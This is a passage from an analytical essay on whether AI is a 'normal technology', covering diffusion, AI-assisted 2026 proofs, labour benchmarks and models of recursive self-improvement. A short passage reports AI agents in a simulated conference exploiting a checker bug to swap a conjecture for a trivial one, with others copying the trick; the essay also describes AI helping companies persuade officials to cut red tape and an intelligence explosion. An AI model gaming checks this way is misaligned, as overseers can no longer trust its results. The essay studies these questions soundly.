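The economic historian Paul David measured how long electrification took. According to *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of mechanical drive in American factories in 1899, and electrification took about forty years from the first power stations to reach the halfway mark. The growth rate of productivity then rose by five percentage points in the decade after 1919. The IMF (2025) recounts that the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found steam was also slow, bringing gains in Britain only after 1830, partly because the industries that used it were at first too small to affect the whole economy. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* compares electric motors with computers,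 which the economist Robert Solow complained in 1987 were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

However, the forty years include time that some owners spent waiting for power lines to reach them, as well as time spent rearranging factories. *Gains from factory electrification* follows individual manufacturers in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Those that electrified raised their output and productivity compared with those that did not. Factories near hydroelectric plants were more likely to electrify, and the delays had a lot to do with transmission lines and access to finance.

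AI is delivered over networks that already exist. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that new capabilities now reach users instantly, and think this has probably made diffusion slightly faster. The effect could be larger if most of the forty years electricity took went on building the grid rather than redesigning the work. In that case electricity would be a poor guide to AI, but the national figures cannot be used to separate the time spent on each.

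### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also have an argument about what a superintelligence could do if there were no delays. They argue that intelligence is the wrong thing to measure, and that the single scale on which writers on superintelligence often place animals, people and future machines is not well defined. In their view, AI's effects depend on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Like the researchers who study cumulative culture, they think people owe this power mainly to tools and institutions and not to better brains, but they count AI among the tools. The comparison that matters to them is therefore between AI and people who are using AI.

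In that comparison, a person using an AI can do as well as the AI alone without contributing anything. For some years after Deep Blue, a strong chess player with a computer could beat a computer alone, but the best programs now gain little or nothing from a human partner. A person who plays whatever move the program suggests is exactly as good as the program. The same could happen in business. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* discusses an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI systems, and asks what is normal about that. Such an executive would keep the legal power to overrule the AI, which has some value, but would have trouble knowing when to use it if they no longer understood the decisions.

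*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply to the essay from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. It answers the complaint that intelligence has no single scale with a 2017 parody, which argues by the same reasoning that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size is hard to define too, since a snake 40 feet long and 6 inches wide is bigger than a person in one way and smaller in another, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. The parody is a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but it does not address the point about power, because it does not show that a more intelligent system could do more with the same factories and laws.

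Narayanan thinks people fall short at different tasks for different reasons. At chess, they cannot calculate enough, so a machine that calculates more can far outperform them. In medical research, they lack knowledge that nobody has yet, and somebody has to run experiments to get it. In writing, the task itself limits how well it can be done. He thinks most tasks are unlike chess. Mathematics is evidently like chess and is a large exception, since AI proved some of its most famous conjectures in 2026.

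The essay claims that people are already close to the limit at two tasks, forecasting political events such as elections and persuading others to act against their own interests. It predicts that AI will not do much better than trained people at either task, particularly if the human forecasters work in teams with simple software.

Arithmetic makes the claim about forecasting clearer. A common way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the probability given and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know, a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning. A perfect forecaster says 70 per cent and can expect a score of

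$$0.7 \times (1 - 0.7)^2 + 0.3 \times (0 - 0.7)^2 = 0.21$$

A forecaster who says 60 per cent can expect a score of 0.22. This fairly large misjudgement adds only 0.01, and no amount of intelligence will bring the expected score below 0.21. Narayanan and Kapoor call that 0.21 "irreducible error".

But this limit is fixed only for a given stock of information. If a forecaster's data justified a probability of 95 per cent, the expected score would fall to about 0.05. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that better polling lowers the limit, and expect it to help human forecasters as well as machines. That seems right for polls, but less likely for evidence that only a machine could read in time, such as millions of local news reports in a hundred languages.

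The AI Futures Project sees no reason to put the limit at the human level. It suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor would have put it at the level of professional pundits in 1980, and in 2010 at that of the "superforecasters", whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified by their unusually good records. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this misreads them, because they never thought biology fixed what people can do. Both sides appeal to the history of forecasting. Forecasting kept improving, which counts against a ceiling at any past level, but it improved through methods that people could use, as the essay would lead one to expect. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting may have little room left to improve, so persuasion is the better test.

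### The position in 2026

Narayanan restated the view in a July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework remains correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. The 2025 guide had presented the framework as holding even if AI improved itself, because self-improvement cannot remove obstacles outside the machine. Only a footnote admitted that Narayanan and Kapoor were more likely to be wrong if AI did improve itself. Making the exception part of the claim is more candid, but anyone who expects self-improvement soon can accept the framework and still expect it to apply only briefly.

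Narayanan then argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, because the later stages still have to follow. He told the audience, many of whom build these systems, that they faced a choice. People who expect AI to replace them within a few years may try to get rich before their skills become worthless, while those who expect it to amplify what they can do should build skills that complement it. He thinks there has never been a better time to do so. He called the future he hopes for human and AI "co-superintelligence". The phrase is surprising because he co-wrote an essay that called superintelligence incoherent, but it fits the essay's view that the relevant unit is a person with tools.

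The philosopher Dan Williams is broadly sympathetic to this kind of scepticism but thinks it concedes a great deal. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) divides the opposing view into three claims: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce systems far better than any person at nearly every cognitive task, and those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Each claim is about the direction of change as well as its speed and scale. Williams says the best sceptical arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence patchier and weaker, and transformation more gradual, not that AI is heading in a different direction. None of these arguments is decisive, so sceptics have to allow that the other side may also be right about speed.

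This describes Narayanan's keynote well. It fits the 2025 essay less well, because someone who thinks an idea is incoherent disputes whether it can come about at all, not only when. Narayanan and Kapoor did say, though, that they expect AI far more advanced than today's and do not claim that progress will stop there. They declined to guess what follows, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have usefully predicted computers. Williams's point is strongest here. If the disputed changes are forty years away rather than four, people have longer to prepare, but many of those who will live through them have already been born.

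*AI is not normal technology* grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually, at least at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is logically sound, since a new kind of technology can still spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that they propose only to treat AI as people have treated other powerful technologies until specific evidence counts against doing so, not to sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They admit that many readers find this proposal almost tautological.

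Audrey Watters, a writer on educational technology, objects from the opposite side. Watters (2026) argues in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* that the word "normal" implies its own story, in which technology always moves toward progress. She draws on David Noble's *Forces of Production*, a history of industrial automation in post-war America. Noble argued that engineers worked within limits set by owners and the military, and that talk of disembodied progress protected them from political scrutiny. Watters wants people to ask who has power over whom, and insists that they can refuse.

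Part of Watters's criticism does not apply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who explicitly reject technological determinism and value the long path from laboratory to use because it gives people many chances to intervene. Her claim that AI does not work as advertised is also hard to maintain in general after the mathematics of 2026. But her criticism does apply to the vocabulary of "barriers" and "speed limits". In those terms, a hospital's rejection of a diagnostic tool is a delay, as if the hospital were bound to accept the tool eventually. The example of electric motors encourages this reading, because all factories did end up with them.

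Narayanan and Kapoor also use "power" differently from Watters. They mean humanity's ability to change its surroundings, while Watters means some people's ability to command others. A technology can increase humanity's abilities slowly while quickly changing who has power over whom, as when an employer uses software to watch every worker in a warehouse without producing much more. Narayanan and Kapoor know this and name inequality among the harms they expect, but their four stages do not measure it.

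### Machines that install themselves

The most direct challenge to the analogy is that AI might be able to redesign the factory around it, which an electric motor could not do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports this argument and credits it to the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. On this argument, a sufficiently capable system could fit itself to an organisation, learn on the job like a new employee and remove the obstacles to its own use. The pace at which earlier technologies spread would then be no guide to how quickly AI will spread.

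The AI Futures Project adds that cautious institutions do not determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital spends months discussing a sepsis tool, but its doctors can consult a chatbot immediately without asking anybody. In the project's scenario, only three adopters matter much at first: AI companies, governments and armed forces. The companies face little regulation and already use their newest models. Once they had superintelligence, it could help them with everything else, including persuading officials to cut red tape.

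It also disputes the lesson of self-driving cars. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, so learning to drive need not take two decades. The cars took so long because current AI needs far more examples than a person does, and this could change. This argument applies to learning to drive, but not to proving that a driver is safe. Americans suffer roughly one road death for every 100 million miles they drive. A new fleet would have to cover about 300 million miles without a death before its makers could be 95 per cent confident that its death rate was lower, however few miles it had needed to learn. The makers could get an answer sooner by measuring more common kinds of crash, or perhaps by using a very good simulation.

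AI could plainly do much of the work of adoption, such as connecting old software to new, rewriting manuals, training staff and planning a better factory layout. Other parts need somebody's consent. A regulator has to approve the drug, an insurer has to accept the risk and a union may have to agree to the new shifts. Even if AI prepared all the paperwork overnight, adoption would still have to wait for their approval. Narayanan and Kapoor say that when they look at actual workflows, the parts AI speeds up are seldom the bottlenecks. They add that in law, faster drafting can simply lead both sides to file more.

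Competition can get around some of these delays. A new firm has no old machinery to remove, and if it needs a tenth of the staff, it can undercut established firms that are still deciding how to change. This helps less in medicine, aviation or energy, where a new firm needs the same licences as everyone else.

### How the forecasts differ from those of *AI 2027*

Both sides expect AI to take over more and more of AI research, and they expect the change to be continuous. It could still be steep, since, as the AI Futures Project remarks, the face of Mount Everest is continuous too. Smooth progress inside the laboratories will therefore not settle their disagreement, which is about what happens outside the laboratories.

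| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI research become self-accelerating? | No date; in 2025 they thought the field nowhere close | Within two to ten years of its reply |
| What happens then? | Outside obstacles still hold back its effects | Capability jumps, and AI helps to remove the obstacles |
| Who sets the pace of adoption? | In high-stakes work, the institutions that answer for mistakes | The most aggressive users, above all AI companies, governments and armed forces |
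| Can AI far surpass trained people at persuasion? | No | Nothing suggests that the limit is at the human level |
| What will people do at work? | More and more of it will consist of directing and checking AI | AI will be able to do the directing as well |

Narayanan and Kapoor have made few dated predictions. They told the *AI 2027* team that the world in 2027 would look much as it did in 2025, but declined to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think such scenarios make sense only to people who already share the other side's assumptions. Since they expect change "over decades", many years of little change, or even of considerable change, would not refute their view.

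This case would be hard to sustain if the slowest institutions suddenly sped up. Suppose AI systems come to do most of the research at the leading companies. If drug approvals, power stations and new factories still take about as long five years later, the outside obstacles are as hard to overcome as Narayanan and Kapoor believe. If those times fall by half or more within two or three years, and the firms and agencies involved credit AI with the change, AI will have sped up these institutions in a way the electric motor never could.

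## How far AI goes beyond what people have already worked out

The two views also disagree about what AI could do even if slow institutions didn't delay it. On the abstract view, the limit of human knowledge is no special barrier for a machine, so a system that learns from people should eventually go beyond what they have worked out. On the embedded view, AI will keep depending on people, because it uses concepts they formed, relies on checks they built and works on problems they thought worth solving.

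Language models make this hard to test, because they all start from human writing. An earlier program, AlphaZero, did not.

### Learning without human examples

In 2017 DeepMind extended the method behind AlphaGo Zero to chess and to shogi, a similar Japanese game. The new program, AlphaZero, started with the rules and no recorded games. Its neural network took in a position and gave a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of who would win. A search used these estimates to choose which lines of play to explore. AlphaZero played millions of games against itself this way, and training adjusted the network so that its estimates came closer to the moves the search had ranked highest and to the results of the games. This improved the searches in later games. In a 1,000-game match published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional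 chess programs, lost 6 and drew the rest.

AlphaZero also learned concepts that chess players did not have. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Lisa Schut and colleagues, 2023) searched its network for concepts missing from human games and chose positions that illustrated them. Four grandmasters studied the positions and then did better on new ones that involved the same concepts.

So a machine can go beyond people without studying them, at least in a closed game. In mathematics, as in chess, a program can check the result. But a proof can use any definition someone invents, so a mathematician has no short list of legal moves to choose from.

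### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. A standard formula gives about 78,628, which is 130 too many. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture which implies that such errors never grow much faster than the square root of the number you count up to, which for a million is 1,000. Proving or disproving his conjecture is still one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

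On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model, Claude. Claude had failed at the same problem in August. According to Anthropic, an employee had asked it to settle the hypothesis, and it produced a lesser result that extended earlier mathematicians' ideas.

Alpöge also supplied the initial direction. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. One of those proofs, by Sergei Stepanov, relies on *multiplicity*. For example, (x − 3)² has a double zero at 3, because both the polynomial and its derivative are zero there. A whole number such as 12 can't be differentiated in this way, so ordinary primes seemed to offer nothing similar. Alpöge had a simple setting in which two ideas worked together, and he guided Claude towards the corresponding situation for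 primes. After that, Alpöge says in a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Claude's most surprising suggestion was to link theta lifts, an existing technique for turning one highly symmetrical function into another, in a chain. Each link imitates one degree of multiplicity. For a sum over the primes up to X, the chain has about √X links, or a thousand when X is a million. The rest of the argument, which *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) maps step by step, also uses advanced tools that people had developed, including Galois representations. The work took about six weeks, and Alpöge's timeline begins with an argument that OpenAI had announced in October.

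Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. Apart from its own files, the proof depends directly only on Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that mathematicians have built together. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out that researchers can reuse anything in the library indefinitely, so Lean gets easier as more people use it. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had already added a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib, which they describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025).

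Nobody could read the proof's 17 million lines, so volunteers checked them by computer. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled it. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis and not an easier one, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted every step. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false result. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) describes building one of them that summer, after AI models had become very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel.

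Comparing the statements was a sensible precaution. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents protested and tried to alert the organisers.

People built these checking tools, but AI now does much of the work with them. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo and Andrew Sutherland at MIT, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), both used Anthropic's coding agent to run their checks. Anthropic reports that in a separate project Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and that the proof is more than five times as long as all of Mathlib. Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the Riemann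 proof to 76,000 lines.

Human understanding has lagged behind the checking. For *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with help from three AI systems. The draft of 22 November still reduced the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it did not prove outright.

People might have reached the same result without AI. Months earlier, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared with other mathematicians a draft proof of more than 900 pages, written without AI. Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready and has many problems. If someone completes it, Claude will have been first to a result that people could also reach, which is a lesser achievement than finding one they could not.

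### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

Engineers routinely use the Navier–Stokes equations to describe how fluids flow, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed after a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize problems. The prize rules accept a proof of blow-up in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

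OpenAI published such a proof, checked by computer, on 8 September 2026. As Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. One agent would need about a hundred years to work that many hours.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, was working on the problem with Alpöge. He says OpenAI took up their method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen it. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

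If Buckmaster is right, the agents completed an argument whose central idea came from outside OpenAI. They would still have done an extraordinary amount of mathematics in under four days, but the result would be much weaker evidence that machines can find such an idea themselves. If OpenAI is right, the agents both found the idea and completed the argument. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, a blow-up with no outside force, but they also had a great deal of help from AI, so their project doesn't show what people can do alone either.

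### An operator with no invariant subspace

The third result needed much less human guidance. An operator is a rule that turns each vector in a space into another vector. If the operator keeps every vector from a smaller space within that smaller space, the smaller space is an *invariant subspace*. When a globe spins, for example, every point on its axis stays on the axis.

Mathematicians had asked for decades whether the same is true in Hilbert space, where a vector can be an endless list of numbers. They wanted to know whether every well-behaved operator there has an invariant subspace other than the zero vector alone or the whole space. For example, one operator moves every number one place along and puts a zero at the front. It turns any list that starts with a zero into another such list, so those lists form an invariant subspace.

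On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a paper in which Claude built an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Anthropic credits the argument to an internal research model, and says its own researchers read it, confirmed it and improved the presentation. The Lean version of the proof is only 3,753 lines long, but it also relies on Mathlib, an existing library of formalized mathematics. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), by the website Go Check Yourself, rebuilt the proof separately and ran it through three checkers, which all accepted it.

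Claude could learn from the work of Per Enflo and Charles Read, who in the 1980s built operators of this kind for Banach spaces, a broader class that includes Hilbert space. But in 2023 Enflo posted a paper concluding that every operator on Hilbert space has an invariant subspace. Claude's result contradicts a leading expert on the problem, so Claude could not have reached it by repeating what experts had written. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has already published a self-contained explanation of the argument, so people can follow it.

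### What the proofs rule out

Some people think these results show that machine reasoning has become general. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the proof to Move 37, which experts at first took for a mistake when AlphaGo played it against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking.

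Yudkowsky makes a narrower claim in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes. He expects the methods to generalise to anything with a definite test, including improving AI. He also answers the suspicion that AI companies simply picked famous problems that happen to suit machines, by pointing out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign years in advance. Bostrom used it as an example in his 2014 book. The suspicion was reasonable after OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October, because readers could not tell how many other problems its models had failed to solve.

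If reasoning transfers well, AI that keeps solving famous problems should not stay poor at unrelated work for years. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Kai Williams (2026) raises the possibility that models will prove great theorems but struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky's version is harder to refute, because most of the work of planning a wedding has no definite test.

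On the other reading, the results belong largely to the generations of mathematicians who developed the tools and to the community that built Lean. This is true, but human mathematicians also depend on earlier work. Andrew Wiles relied on work by many others when he proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, and nobody takes that as a sign that he could not reason. To make a point about AI in particular, someone who holds the embedded view has to claim that AI will fail where a person with the same library could succeed.

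One such claim is Collins and Thorne's prediction that AI will fail where experts disagree about evidence. The proofs do not test it, because mathematicians rarely disagree in this way. Another possible claim is that AI will not pose good problems of its own. The results do not test that either, because people had posed all three problems and already judged them important.

The results count against the idea that large models on their own can only rearrange what people already know. People already had the techniques used in the Riemann proof but had not seen how to combine them. Most human discoveries would also be rearrangements if combining known techniques in a new way counted as one.

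### Work for clients

Most paid work can't be checked automatically the way a formal proof can. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for money, such as architectural drawings, animated advertisements and small video games. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent received the client's brief and any accompanying files, and had to deliver the finished work. Human evaluators compared the agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as at least equally good.

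In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Other agents handed in files that would not open, or videos that lasted a few seconds when the client wanted several minutes. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had each scored about 21 per cent. With 240 projects, chance could easily move a score of 41.3 per cent by about six points either way, which is too little to explain the rise.

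The rise is good evidence that AI is improving at work that no program can grade. It is weaker evidence that mathematical reasoning transfers to other work, because AI companies also pay professionals to write and grade examples of ordinary work. A cleaner test would take two identical versions of a model, give only one extra training in mathematics, and compare them on projects that neither had been trained on.

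Mazeika and colleagues left out of their index jobs that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. The clients had already decided what they wanted, written it down and gathered the files. In many jobs, this preparation is the hard part. An architect may spend weeks discovering that a couple who asked for a bigger kitchen really want somewhere quiet to work. The index doesn't measure that kind of work, so AI could score highly and still depend on people to supply the context.

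The index also cannot measure how far AI goes beyond people. An adequate logo and a brilliant one each count as one success. Even a score of 100 per cent would show only that AI could match individual freelancers on projects with a clear brief, which is far below the standard of ten thousand experts that Genewein and colleagues set for superintelligence.

### The abstraction barrier

The human record could limit machines more deeply if systems trained on human concepts cannot form basic new ones. Genewein and colleagues discuss this hypothesis, called the abstraction barrier, which comes from Alexander Lerchner, a member of the group. He argues that computation alone cannot discover such concepts, because a being that experiences the world must first connect symbols with physical reality. On this view, a language model gets concepts such as "force" and "cause" from people, and it might become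 superhuman in speed and memory without ever forming a new basic concept.

Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

That is probably right, but a person educated in 1650 could not have done it either. Physicists took 228 years to get from Newton's *Principia* to general relativity, even with telescopes, laboratories and colleagues. The thought experiment shows that nobody can skip the intermediate steps by thinking alone. It would show that machines face a special barrier only if the model had the same instruments and a comparable amount of time and still failed.

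Genewein and colleagues suggest that very large groups of AI systems might far exceed people even if each system were limited to human concepts. They add that developers might overcome this barrier by building systems that learn from raw sensor data and from acting in the world. New concepts would then need to be tested against reality, which might slow progress to the pace of experimental science.

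The 2026 proofs are weaker evidence on this than they seem. In a March interview that Kai Williams quotes, the mathematician Terence Tao said that proving the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. From what mathematicians have understood so far, Claude's proof looks more like a new connection. It uses theta lifts, Galois representations and multiplicity, which are all human concepts. The proof shows that a machine can get much further with existing concepts than people had, which makes the barrier less important if it exists.

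AlphaZero is better evidence that machines can form their own concepts, since Schut and colleagues found such concepts in it and taught them to grandmasters. But AlphaZero's programmers had already divided its world into pieces and squares. Lerchner's claim is about making that first division, which a machine doesn't have to do in chess or mathematics.

Researchers could test the claim directly by simulating a world with invented physical laws, so that no textbook could contain the answers. They would give a system only raw measurements and let it run experiments. Lerchner would be wrong if the system introduced a quantity that its designers had not supplied, as physicists once introduced energy, and used it to predict new kinds of event. Repeated failure would support him, provided that people with the same instruments and enough time could succeed.

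Mathematics could provide a different test. Mathematicians keep a definition when it helps them solve problems other than the one it was made for. If they begin to use an AI system's definitions in work unrelated to the original proof, that system will have added to human concepts as well as combined them. Kai Williams thinks the Riemann proof is still too long and too rough for anyone to tell whether it contains such ideas.

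## Whether AI research can keep speeding itself up

Discoveries in AI research can improve the next AI system, unlike a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If AI systems come to do that research as well as they now prove theorems, each improvement could make the next one come sooner, as I. J. Good expected. Research would keep speeding up only if the systems' pace of work grew more quickly than the difficulty of their problems.

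### Bostrom's ratio and a growth model

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expresses the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further improvement takes. At first people supply nearly all the effort. Once the system supplies most of it, each gain in intelligence increases optimisation power, and growth speeds up unless recalcitrance rises at least as fast.

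Bostrom thought recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, might be low. Programmers might be one insight away from a much better design, or a machine that had just learned to read well might absorb whole libraries. But we can't use his ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance to predict how fast a system will improve until somebody estimates recalcitrance.

One measure of recalcitrance, *r*, comes from economists' growth models. It is the number of times the quality of AI software doubles each time the total research ever done on it doubles, where quality means how much useful work the software gets out of the same chips. A high *r* means low recalcitrance.

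For quality to double, total research has to grow by a factor of 2 to the power of 1/r, so each doubling takes that many times as much research as the one before. But if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as good also does research twice as fast. The time from one doubling to the next therefore changes by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r - 1}$$

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If r is 2, the next takes about 8.5 months and the one after that 6. If r is 0.7, they take about 16 and 22 months. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes 12 months. In all three cases, ideas get harder to find and machines do all the research, so neither fact determines whether progress speeds up.

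In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, guessed that r was about 1.2 but could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6. Depending on where r falls in that range, AI progress could either explode or steadily slow down.

### When a fifth of the work is waiting

The model assumes that better software speeds up every part of research. Some parts are slow for other reasons. For example, researchers have to wait for a training run to finish before they can see the result. If 20 per cent of research time is waiting that nothing can shorten, as with the medical trials in Sotala's example, research as a whole can become at most five times faster.

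When r is 2, the first doubling's 12 months now consist of 9.6 months of work and 2.4 of waiting. The work shrinks as before, but the waiting doesn't, so the next two doublings take 9.2 and 7.2 months instead of 8.5 and 6. No doubling ever takes less than 2.4 months, so progress eventually stops accelerating. But software that doubles in quality every 2.4 months improves 32-fold in a year, so a bottleneck can prevent an endless explosion and still leave progress far faster than anything seen so far. If harder ideas also needed longer experiments, the waiting would grow and limit progress more.

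Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, applies similar arithmetic to programming. If half of a team's time goes on work other than writing code, and code can't replace that work, even instant coding can at most double the team's output. Conversely, if a company's code output much more than doubles, either the other work was not a strict bottleneck or much of the new code is worth less than the old.

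### Why measurements cannot settle it

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) examines the *generation time*, his term for how long it takes one AI system to help build a better one. Microphone feedback also builds up in steps. If the microphone is 30 metres from the loudspeaker, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, because sound takes that long to travel between them. In AI, the generation time depends on what is being improved. Designing a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades, developing a better training method takes months, and rewriting the software around a model can take seconds.

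Capability can grow towards infinity by a particular date only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough. If they never fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations fit in before that date, however much each one adds. In a 1985 example by Ray Solomonoff, AIs do the research and keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. If the doublings instead took 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total time would grow without limit and there would be no such date.

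Ord distinguishes growth that is faster than exponential from growth that approaches infinity at a finite time. The usual economic models treat the two as the same. Ord thinks the first is much easier to achieve, because the second would require shortening training runs to nothing, which nobody can do.

Measurements taken at any point cannot show whether progress will keep speeding up, because that depends on all the generations still to come. Suppose a company's software has doubled in 12 months, then 8.5, then 6. The next doublings might take 4.2 and 3 months, as the model with r of 2 predicts, or they might all take 6 because a training run lasts that long. The record up to now would be the same either way. A slow start doesn't rule out an explosion either, since a company whose progress is slowing might find a much quicker way to train. Ord accepts that a measured speed-up is some evidence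 for an explosion, but only limited evidence without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve.

In Ord's own picture, progress is first exponential at human speed, then accelerates as machines take over the research, settles into a much faster exponential at machine speed, and finally levels off. This is less dramatic than a singularity but not obviously safer. A tenfold speed-up would bring a decade's progress every year, even if growth stayed exponential.

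### Thorstad, Naam and Salvaggio

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the singularity hypothesis needs rapid growth to continue for a long time, while its supporters mostly describe short bursts, such as the gain from reading the world's libraries, which a machine can make only once. He added that good ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

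That estimate supports Thorstad less than it seems to. In the same period the number of transistors doubled about 20 times, while research effort doubled a little more than four times, which gives an r of about 5. If chips had been able to do the research, progress would have sped up enormously, even though each doubling was harder than the last. Bloom's figures for the whole American economy imply an r of about a third. So research may or may not speed itself up when ideas get harder to find, and nobody knows whether AI software is more like chips or the economy.

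Thorstad also pointed out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. Ord has a good answer, which is that chess ratings use a logarithmic scale. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in ratings means exponential growth in odds. But this answer also weakens the case against Thorstad, since a graph that shows AI improving faster and faster may look that way because of the scale it uses.

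The objection about short bursts is the hardest to answer. Supporters can only reply that a burst may be enough, because ten doublings improve software about a thousandfold.

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, used Intel as a counterexample in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*, an essay from the mid-2010s. Intel's tens of thousands of employees used computers full of its chips to design better chips. The company was far more capable than any individual engineer, but it improved steadily rather than explosively. Naam also argued that the difficulty of designing a mind probably grows faster than the mind's intelligence. If a mind twice as intelligent is four times as hard to design, each successor will take longer than the last.

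Intel's faster chips helped its engineers design the next ones, but did not make the engineers think faster. If AI designed AI, each improvement would also improve the designer. Yudkowsky had made the same point about Engelbart's team. Naam's arithmetic about difficulty is correct, but assuming that doubling intelligence is four times as hard is the same as assuming that r is 0.5, and the value of r is in dispute.

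Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, and worries that a closed loop would produce noise, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and turns any sound into a howl. Today's agents are many copies of one model, and without more variety they tend to converge on the same tasks. Salvaggio quotes a technical paper that describes every improvement loop as "a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment".

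For a forecast, it makes little difference whether the "self" in self-improvement includes people. Ord counts loops in which people still do almost all the work, and if a company's staff and models together improve its AI twice as fast, the pace has doubled however the work was divided. Salvaggio's point about the signal matters more. AI research does have an outside signal, because engineers can train a model and see whether it scores better. That works for abilities they know how to test, but Salvaggio is right that nobody has shown it works for the rest.

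### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines a model's results on many tests.

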